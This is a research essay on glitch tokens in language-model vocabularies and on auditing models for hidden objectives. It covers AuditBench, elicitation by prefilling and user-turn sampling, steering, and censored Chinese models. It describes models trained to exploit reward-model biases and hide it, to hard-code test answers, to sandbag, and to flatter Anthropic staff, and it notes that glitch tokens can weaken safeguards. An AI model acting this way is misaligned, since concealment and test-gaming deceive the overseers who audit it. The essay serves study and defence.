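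Token probabilities are a less clear signal than an instruction's length, because almost any change to a prompt shifts them a little and the investigator has to decide how large a shift counts. Chips also offer other signals. *Speculating the entire x86-64 Instruction Set In Seconds*, a 2021 blog post, describes finding practically every instruction through a side channel, an indirect trace of the chip's internal activity. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) guides its tests by tracking which parts of the microcode they exercise. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be reading its activations.

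Results are also harder to repeat with a chat model than with a processor. A processor normally gives the same result for the same instruction and starting state, so one run can expose a difference. A chat model's replies vary because the software usually picks tokens at random. If one prompt produces a strange answer 1% of the time and another does so 2% of the time, an investigator would need about 2,300 replies to each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but it also hides unlikely answers.

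Majority voting makes little sense for comparing models from different companies, because no standard requires them to give the same answer. It would make more sense for comparing copies of the same published weights at several hosting companies. If one copy consistently behaved differently, the likely cause would be the host's software or a change to the weights.

A language model also has no specification that covers all its inputs. The chat format comes closest, and an investigator could systematically leave out, repeat or reorder its roles and markers. Developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave, but these describe aims in prose and don't give the correct output for a particular input.

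Like the 6502, the model has no undefined-instruction error. It computes something for any sequence of tokens within its length limit. A refusal isn't equivalent to such an error, because the model can refuse an ordinary request and answer a bizarre one. The vocabulary lists every token the model accepts, but unlike the 6502's opcode table, it doesn't show which ones the makers left without a purpose.

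## Glitch tokens: inputs a language model accepts but barely learned

Glitch tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data. The model accepts them like any other input but responds oddly, for example by repeating the wrong word or replying with an insult. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), a username that ChatGPT repeated back as "distribute" in January 2023. Anyone could get this result by typing into the chat window, but the researchers who discovered it had been studying the weights of an open model.

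### How a token enters the vocabulary but not the training

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single letters (strictly, single bytes) and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The developers then train the model on a much larger collection of text, often filtered differently.

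Suppose the sample contains the username "zorp" five times, the word "or" four times and the word "at" three times. If the procedure settles ties by taking the pair that comes first, it makes these merges:

| Step | Most common pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + r | 9 | or |
| 2 | z + or | 5 (tied with or + p) | zor |
| 3 | zor + p | 5 | zorp |
| 4 | a + t | 3 | at |

The procedure never deletes a token, so "zor" stays in the vocabulary even though it occurs in the sample only as part of "zorp". If the developers remove usernames from the training text, the model often sees "or" and "at" but never "zorp" or "zor". If they keep the usernames, the model learns "zorp" but still not "zor". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives a real example from GPT-2, whose vocabulary contains both the username " TheNitromeFan" and the useless fragment " TheNitrome".

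A token missing from the training text causes two problems, because a model uses one table to read tokens and another to score possible next tokens. In the input table, training updates a token's row only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the row keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks the row by one part in 100,000, less than 1% of it is left after 500,000 steps, and the model receives almost no signal from the token.

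In the output table, every row changes at every step, because the model gives every token a probability and training corrects all of them. The correction to the row of token $i$ is

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $h$ is the model's final running total, $p_i$ is the probability it gave the token, $y_i$ is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 if not, and $\eta$ is the step size. For an absent token, $y_i$ is always 0, so every correction pushes its row away from $h$. All the absent tokens move in much the same direction, and the model learns never to produce them. This is why a model may be unable to read a glitch token and also unable to write it.

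### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found faulty tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Their method works better if tokens with related meanings have similar rows in the input table. To check for this, they sorted the tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each one, expecting it to represent the cluster's theme. Instead, the same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they usually didn't belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

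Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which is how they got the answer "distribute". They then switched to an instruction-following version of GPT-3 because its interface let them set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. They worded the request to repeat a string in twelve different ways. The model often evaded the request with replies such as "I can't hear you", gave a different word, or spelled out nonsense. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk". For " guiActiveUn" it alternated between "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", although the answer should not change at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that the leading answers had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

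They then tested whether the GPT-3 model could repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It repeated most of them correctly, which left a few thousand candidates. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and narrowed them down to 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and the other 133 as "truly weird".

The evasive replies make sense if the token's row is nearly empty. The model then receives almost nothing between the quotation marks, so it is in effect being asked to repeat a blank, and "I can't hear you" is a reasonable continuation. The insults are harder to explain. They probably don't reflect anything specific about the tokens, since small changes to the prompt, such as a different kind of quotation mark, could produce completely different replies.

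Glitch tokens have no typical location that holds for every model. Rumbelow and Watkins first thought, wrongly, that they were the tokens with the smallest embedding rows. They then found that in GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, many were among the closest to the average of all the rows, but in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to be as far from it as possible. A commenter on their post pointed out that this is probably because GPT-2 uses a single table for both input and output, so corrections to the output push the shared row away from the average. GPT-J has separate tables, so those corrections don't move its input rows.

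In February 2023, ChatGPT began to handle the glitch tokens normally, and Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI seemed to have patched it. Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, now considers it more likely that OpenAI had switched to a model with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. He also found that the GPT-3 model had changed while keeping the same name. In early 2023 it answered the token "?????-?????-" with the same insult every time, and he concluded that it could not repeat the token. By the end of the year it repeated the token correctly about 97% of the time. He does not know why, and outsiders can no longer investigate because OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models in January 2024.

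### Searching for glitch tokens systematically

Land and Bartolo worked out how to find such tokens without relying on luck. They first discard tokens that ordinary text can never produce. They then rank the rest using the weights. If the model has separate tables, they look for the shortest input rows. If it has one shared table, they take the average row $u$ of some tokens they know to be unused, and look for other rows that point the same way:

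$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A distance $d_i$ near 0 means training has pushed token $i$ in the same direction as the unused tokens. Finally, they test the top 2% of the ranking with prompts that get a model to repeat almost any normal token. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

They could check this method on OLMo because its training data is public. The ranking closely followed how often each token had appeared in training. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens by testing all 49,575 eligible tokens. Testing only the 993 highest-ranked tokens was enough to confirm 175 of the 191, or 92%.

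Their results also support the explanation that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between two bodies of text:

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed tokens, out of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, with small changes | 178 |

Both vocabularies produced many more glitch tokens when other developers reused them with different training data. The models also differ in size and training method, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. A single file in the sample can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, including a word for eastern Swiss German, to one list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

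In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues examined seven models with three vocabularies, totalling 182,517 tokens. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and identified 7,895 glitch tokens that failed at least one task. Glitch tokens often had similar rows in the input table, so they built a tool called GlitchHunter that uses this similarity to find them. GlitchHunter links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests 5% of each cluster. It then drops the clusters with no failures and repeats the process on the rest.

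GlitchHunter found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens in eight open models, but 99.44% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens. It took an average of 73 minutes, compared with about six hours for testing the entire vocabulary. For models of this size, it seems better to test the entire vocabulary than to miss more than a third of the glitch tokens, unless a developer has to repeat the search often.

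Another tool, GlitchProber, reads the model's activations and uses a classifier that its makers trained on a sample of known glitch tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, need no such sample and don't assume that glitch tokens have unusual rows. They look for tokens that make the model uncertain when it tries to repeat them. They measure this uncertainty as entropy:

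$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the model's probability that the next token is $v$. If the model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 6.9. GlitchMiner measures the entropy for one token and computes the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the token's row changed slightly. It uses the gradient to estimate the entropy for the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest entropy.

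Across ten open models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner selected were real glitch tokens, and the second 1,000 added 368. GlitchMiner did about 10% better than the earlier methods on the same models. It searches for tokens with high entropy, which measures uncertainty rather than error, so it could overlook consistent mistakes, such as ChatGPT reliably giving "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" over many attempts.

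### The same search on a sealed model

All four of these search methods need the model's weights, or at least its activations. The basic test, asking a model to repeat a token, needs neither and is practical even for a large vocabulary. At one request a second, testing 200,000 tokens takes 2.3 days. Li and colleagues used about 33 tokens of text per entry when they tested GPT-2's entire vocabulary. At that rate, testing 200,000 entries would take about 6.6 million tokens, which one person with API access could easily afford.

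Testing all 40 billion ordered pairs of tokens at the same speed would take about 1,270 years. Some pairs can't occur. In the "zorp" example, a user who types "o" and then "r" always gets the token "or". Excluding such pairs makes the total somewhat lower, but not by enough to make the search practical.

Testing only a shortlist of under-trained tokens makes the search much smaller. Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, or 200 to 2,000 tokens out of 200,000. Testing every ordered pair of these would take between 11 hours and 46 days. This could reveal strange interactions between glitch tokens, but it would miss ordinary tokens that cause trouble only when paired.

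The investigator also has to know what is in the vocabulary. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, but Anthropic has documented its own much less fully. To find candidate glitch tokens for Claude 2, Land and Bartolo used a tokenizer from Anthropic's software tools and looked for long tokens inside even longer ones, like "zor" in "zorp". Some of the candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1. None caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new vocabulary.

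### Using an open model as a circuit diagram

An investigator can look for glitch tokens in a closed model by studying an open relative with the same vocabulary, then testing the results on the closed one. Land and Bartolo did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several open models had reused their vocabulary, so Land and Bartolo used those models' weights to find suspect tokens, such as "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. The method can also help identify a model's relatives. One of Mistral's closed models couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

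A list of glitch tokens from one model may not be right for another, as with Ghazala's bending charts. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a vocabulary, had about 65% of their glitch tokens in common. Two sizes of Llama 2, which also share a vocabulary, had only 34% in common. Models with the same vocabulary have the same tokens, but how well each model learned them depends on its training.

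In 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which it says use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and o4-mini, with extra tokens for the chat format. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every row in the gpt-oss input table, then tried some of the odd tokens on GPT-5, which outsiders can reach only through its interface. About 936 tokens had rows with lengths around 2, while the longest rows had lengths above 200. The tokens with short rows were mostly reserved entries and bytes that never occur in valid text, as one would expect of tokens absent from training.

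The longest rows included common English words but also, more surprisingly, Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites and pieces of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat one of these tokens, the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with the Malayalam word for "people". GPT-5 had evidently learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it, so the token was not completely untrained.

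Finke then asked five OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language of each, four times per model. Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has its own vocabulary, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not too obscure to translate.

The larger gpt-oss model failed every attempt on 26 of the 49 entries. GPT-5 failed every attempt on 15 of those 26 (58%), but on only four of the other 23 (17%). Failure in the open model is therefore a useful sign that the closed model may fail too, but the investigator still has to test each token.

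Finke argues convincingly that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites, because the model could not translate such a token if it had never been trained on it. Finke also says the tokens that the models failed to recognize were probably absent from the training data, which is much less certain. If they had been absent, weight decay should have shrunk their rows, as it seems to have done for the 936 short ones, yet these rows are among the longest. A commenter warned that row length depends on several influences and that the weight-decay argument depends on details of the training.

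Some of these tokens may also have appeared often, but in spam that gave the model little chance to learn what they mean. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model's output table contains prominent clusters of objectionable vocabulary, which the paper attributes to text that occurred too often in training rather than too rarely. The method examines the weights without running the model. Whether the same thing happened in gpt-oss is unknown.

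### Repairing the tokens

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token, the obvious repair, makes the model receive the token's smaller pieces instead. On Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, which increased the total number of glitch tokens. Normal tokens broke because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the merge for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevents the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked normally.

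GlitchPatch leaves the merges alone and replaces the glitch token after the tokenizer has done its work. For each one, it searches for a way to spell the same text with normal tokens, tests the most promising candidates on the model and saves the best in a table. When the glitch token turns up in a user's input, the software swaps in the replacement. Normal tokens stay as they are. Tang and colleagues compared this with three methods that intervene inside the model, using ten open models:

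| Method | What it changes | Average share of glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | Rows of the input table | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained network | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.10% |

This is also good evidence about the cause of the failures. Only the division into tokens changes, while the text and the model stay the same, so the original token must have been the problem in most cases. The fix rate was still 82.2% for tokens that had failed the simple repetition task, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from shorter pieces making words easier to spell or count, which they can do whether or not a token was under-trained.

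A company that runs the model can use GlitchPatch without changing any weights. A chat user cannot choose the token numbers, but adding a space sometimes has a similar effect. In one example, a model describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly describes an icon library when the user types "fort awesome".

### What current models still do

Glitch tokens are still common in recent open models. Tang and colleagues tested the full vocabularies of models including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and 12% to 20% of the tokens failed at least one of three tasks, the same three that Li and colleagues used. A token that the model repeats perfectly still counts as a glitch token if the model miscounts its letters, so the higher rate does not mean that the problem has grown enormously since Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting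 task. Many of the others are probably closer to Rumbelow and Watkins's "merely confused" tokens than to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Glitch tokens can still cause errors in ordinary use. Five models were each tested on a sample of 2,000 of their own glitch tokens. For 70.7% of the tokens, the models failed at least one of three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly, and completing an identifier in computer code. Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%.

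The evidence on closed models is thinner. Finke's tests show that GPT-5 had the problem in 2025. The sources Tang and colleagues cite don't establish their claim that it persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens, which could have many causes. For Opus 5 they cite Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which describes a different kind of failure.

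Hruss found that Claude Opus 5 gives strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss first suspected that it was revealing other users' prompts, but now thinks it treats the message as unfinished and continues it. This fits the model's answers when Hruss asked about the strange text, since it consistently said that the user had written it. With "see the story below", it produces a story. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, reports sending punctuation to the model 649 times after users on X noticed that a row of spaced dashes had a similar effect. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviour after reading about it on Reddit. These inputs consist of common tokens, so a search of the vocabulary for barely learned tokens would not find them. They are more like inputs that break the chat format, because the model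 seems to confuse the user's turn with its own.

Users also found the best-known oddity of 2025 without searching any vocabulary, by asking chatbots whether there was a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included one, but many models answered yes, printed a fish or a horse, retracted it and tried again, sometimes repeatedly. Theia Vogel investigated this with an open Llama model in a blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She applied the model's output table to the running total after each layer to see which tokens scored highest partway through the calculation.

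In the middle layers, Vogel found signs of "sea", "horse" and an emoji together. The model was apparently preparing to write a seahorse emoji as it would a real one, but the output table has no entry for it, so the model wrote the closest available emoji. This is the reverse of a glitch token, which has an entry in the vocabulary that the model never learned to use. Her explanation probably applies to the closed chatbots too, since they made the same mistake, but only their developers can inspect their middle layers.

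## Finding planted behaviours with and without a model's internals

Glitch tokens are easy to check for, because the vocabulary is a finite list and anyone can test whether a model repeats an entry correctly. No such list exists for hidden tendencies, such as a preference for one country's interests, so an investigator who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has none or the search missed them. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a test model know what there is to find, so they can compare investigators who see only the model's replies with investigators who can also read or change its activations.

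### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and had four human teams investigate it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's replies during training in place of human judges, and they can have biases that people don't share. The test model's objective was to exploit these biases, and it learned to hide that it was doing so.

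Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and published the result. They first trained the model on the plain text of synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places, and a country's population in brackets after its name. Then they had the model write several replies to ordinary prompts, counted how many biases each reply catered to, and trained it to prefer the two highest-scoring replies to the two lowest. Finally, they had Claude interrogate the model and trained it to prefer answers that hid the objective. This last stage is consistent with the objective because, according to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit to flaws in training.

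The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, but that stage still made the model exploit them more often, even though the model had been trained only on descriptions of them. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the objective in the original game. Four attempts are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

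An automated investigator can play the game as often as its makers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and examine its activations. Under realistic conditions it found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. (If attempts are independent, five give an even chance of at least one success, but something still has to pick out the right answer.) The tools for reading activations and searching the training data were key to winning, and someone who can only chat with the model has neither. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on a model Anthropic had never seen.

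Marks and colleagues also tried two techniques that don't require access to the model's internals. In user persona sampling, also called user-turn sampling, the model writes the user's next message. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. In third-person sampling, the investigator supplies plain text saying that "the assistant" is behaving strangely and lets the model continue the explanation. This revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At these rates, an investigator needs about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample.

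In the replication, both techniques almost always failed after the concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues drew 100 samples with each. If the true success rate for user-turn sampling were still 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no successes about 30% of the time, so its rate may not have fallen. The other technique's drop from 11.4% is far too large to be due to chance. They had trained their model only against questioning in the normal chat format, but the concealment also spread to plain text.

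They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one position in the text, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and almost all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a recognizable concept. One feature became active when the model catered to a bias, whether by quoting a population or recommending a film, and when it read the documents about the biases. But in the unmodified model, this feature responds mainly to technical writing, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers found it with prompts from their own training data, and they say they don't know whether it would have led an auditing team to the objective. An auditor who saw a feature for technical language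 active in a film recommendation could easily have dismissed it as noise.

### Fifty-six models with known answers

*AuditBench*, with its 56 test models, allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained other copies on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which researchers observed the behaviour, so that these models learned from descriptions of themselves rather than only from examples.

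They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing a model cleaned-up versions of conversations in which it had confessed or by using a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

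The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Every investigator could chat with the target and set its system prompt, and most also had one extra tool. With 16 attempts on each model, every row of this table that gives a single figure rests on 896 audits:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
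|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, writing each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with another model generating many inputs | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling, with another model generating many inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with another model generating many inputs | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
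| A change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator was told that there was a planted behaviour to find, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses. The 58.0% figure is therefore the share of audits in which one of its ten guesses was right. Someone auditing a real model would have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

### Why inputs outside the chat format help

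The three most successful tools all work outside the normal chat format, in which the model writes the assistant's turn. The researchers trained the model not to reveal its planted behaviour in that turn.

Prefilling skips the point where a model usually refuses. Suppose a model begins its reply with "My secret is" once in 10,000 times, and names the real secret in nine out of ten of those replies. Asking the model directly will reveal the secret about once in 11,000 replies, while writing those three words for it will reveal the secret in nine out of ten.

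User-turn sampling, in which a model is made to write user messages, can expose the kind of conversation it was trained on. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. With user-turn sampling, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried claiming different employers and discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. The second result is a little surprising because that training corrected only the assistant's words. Perhaps the assistant's replies mentioned the user's employer often enough for the model to associate the two.

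Text completion has no roles at all, which is closer to how the model learned from the synthetic documents in the first place.

Access to these kinds of input wasn't enough, because the investigator used them badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. With the improved tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results. The gain from 35% to 58% therefore came mostly from searching more broadly with the kinds of input the investigator already had. Ghazala likewise tells benders to try the whole board before moving the first wire.

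Almost all of that gain came from the half of the models that were trained on documents. On these, text completion with many inputs succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The overall rate was 58.0% and each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the average for the other two groups must be about 31%. Those models were never trained on a description of their behaviour, so they have no such text to continue. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best one did 2.1 percentage points better. That gain is within the margin of error, because each tool had only 224 attempts on that group.

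### White-box tools in AuditBench

The investigator did worse with white-box tools than with the best inputs that didn't use the model's internals. Five white-box tools raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on both groups trained with KTO.

Sometimes the tool found the evidence but the investigator didn't understand it. One planted behaviour was to cheat at impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right topic, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. This also happened with evidence from outside the model. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator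 interpreted this as flattery.

In other cases the tool misled it. Steering adds a fixed direction $v$ to the model's running total at every position:

$$h \mapsto h + \alpha v$$

Sheshadri and colleagues took $v$ from the difference between a reply that admits to deception and one that denies it. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

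The investigator did much better with an improved version of the same tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that accounts for where an activation already lies along the honesty direction. This could matter because adding the same amount to every activation can push some too far. If two activations have positions 1 and 6 and the target is 7, adding 6 to both gives 7 and 12. With the new method and a new set of examples for finding the direction, the investigator succeeded in about 83% to 91% of audits of the models that had learned from documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original steering tool.

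This is about as good as text completion on the same models, but the test did not include the harder models that had learned from conversations. *AuditBench* therefore ranks particular tools rather than levels of access. Anyone who has the weights can also prefill replies and drop the chat format, so white-box access can hardly disadvantage an investigator who knows which tools to ignore. Most investigators had only one extra tool, so the results don't show how well a good combination would do.

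### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted small, specific secrets rather than tendencies. One set of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but won't reveal it. A third set gives advice suited to a woman or to a man but denies knowing the user's gender.

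The investigators were very small language models that knew what sort of secret to look for. They received a question that tried to force out the secret, the model's reply, and the output of one technique:

| What the investigator received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| A reply with noise added to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
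| A reply with more random choice of tokens | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Tokens from applying the output table to a middle layer | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Input tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A message sampled from the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Each figure for the instruction is a score out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came.

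Cywiński and colleagues added noise to the activations at one layer, rather than to the weights as Tice and colleagues did. Noise by itself helped very little. The small improvements came mainly from less coherent replies, which sometimes contained a clue such as a gendered emoji. Sampling tokens more randomly, which requires no access to the internals, helped slightly more on all three secrets.

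The white-box techniques look weak on the secret word partly because of the question the model is asked. A model can refuse to answer without representing the word at that moment, so there may be nothing to read. When the researchers instead asked for a hint, which the model can't give without drawing on the word, the investigator's success rate was 42.1% with the reply alone and 84.0% with tokens from a middle layer. Applying the same technique to the unmodified model lowered the investigator's success rate to 19.4%, so the useful information came from the planted secret.

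Prefilling also failed to elicit the word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English token. It worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much stronger white-box results on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on little except the secret, which biased the activations towards it. For the later version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. A planted secret can therefore be artificially easy to read from a model's internals, and researchers who don't correct for this will overrate white-box tools.

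### Why one technique can succeed in one study and fail in another

User-turn sampling appears in all of these studies, and also in one on censored Chinese models, with wildly different results:

| Test models | What they concealed | Result of user-turn sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden-objective model | A general objective | 1.2% of samples were revealing |
| Replication | The same objective | Almost none of 100 samples were revealing |
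| *AuditBench* | 14 tendencies | 53.2% of audits succeeded with many inputs, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat |
| Secret-keeping models | One fact each | Nearly perfect on two secrets, poor on the third |
| Censored Qwen3 models | Facts about Chinese politics and history | Less honest than ordinary chat |

Much of the variation probably comes from the concealment training. The secret-keeping models were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand examples to refuse direct questions, so a technique that avoids direct questions easily gets around that training. The replicated model was trained against an interrogator that adapted over several turns and sometimes wrote the start of the model's replies. Each study's results therefore depend partly on how hard its researchers tried to defeat the technique, and nobody knows how thoroughly a future model might conceal something on its own.

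How well a method works also depends on the kind of secret. A single word or a gender can appear among the tokens ranked highly at a middle layer, but no single token means "becomes more enthusiastic over time". Asking the model to complete a sentence about its secret works only if the secret is something definite. Questioning failed in the sandbagging game, where the models were hiding an ability and their deliberate wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

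The investigators also differed greatly in ability. A 4-billion-weight model can use a short list of tokens but easily struggles with 200 feature descriptions, so Cywiński and colleagues had to give it the longer outputs in stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 was stronger but often neglected its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that having a second model write the inputs will help less as investigators improve. By the same reasoning, a more capable investigator might make better use of the white-box evidence that Haiku misread.

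### Concealment that no researcher planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used open models from Chinese developers instead of planting a behaviour. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so they contain at least some of the information they withhold. The researchers compiled 90 questions, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

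Text completion was again among the best techniques. The prompt looked like a document analysing a conversation, in which a "Chinese AI" had evaded the question, and it ended at the point where an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer. It also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. This is encouraging for people without access to the internals, but the prompt was written by someone who already suspected political censorship. (An auditor without that suspicion wouldn't have known to ask for an unbiased answer.)

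Starting the conversation with 16 questions and truthful answers worked about as well on the larger models. Even random exchanges unrelated to honesty helped, which suggests that a long conversation weakens the censorship whatever it contains. Tice and colleagues hoped to achieve a similar effect with noise, but here the disturbance comes through the input.

Further training on general honesty, with no data about the censored subjects, also worked well. Across ten replies to each question, it raised the share of facts the smaller Qwen3 model gave correctly from 26% to 73%. User-turn sampling failed because the smaller model wrote very short messages and the larger one usually went on to write the assistant's reply too, which was still censored. Casademunt and colleagues found no clear evidence that sparse autoencoders helped.

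These models are a better guide to real concealment than *AuditBench*, but they don't settle how to find accidental behaviours, because their developers trained them to censor. Planted behaviours could be easier than accidental ones to find by reading a model's internals, because a short course of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. They could also be harder to draw out by asking, because researchers train the test models to resist questioning, and nobody does this for an accident they don't know about.

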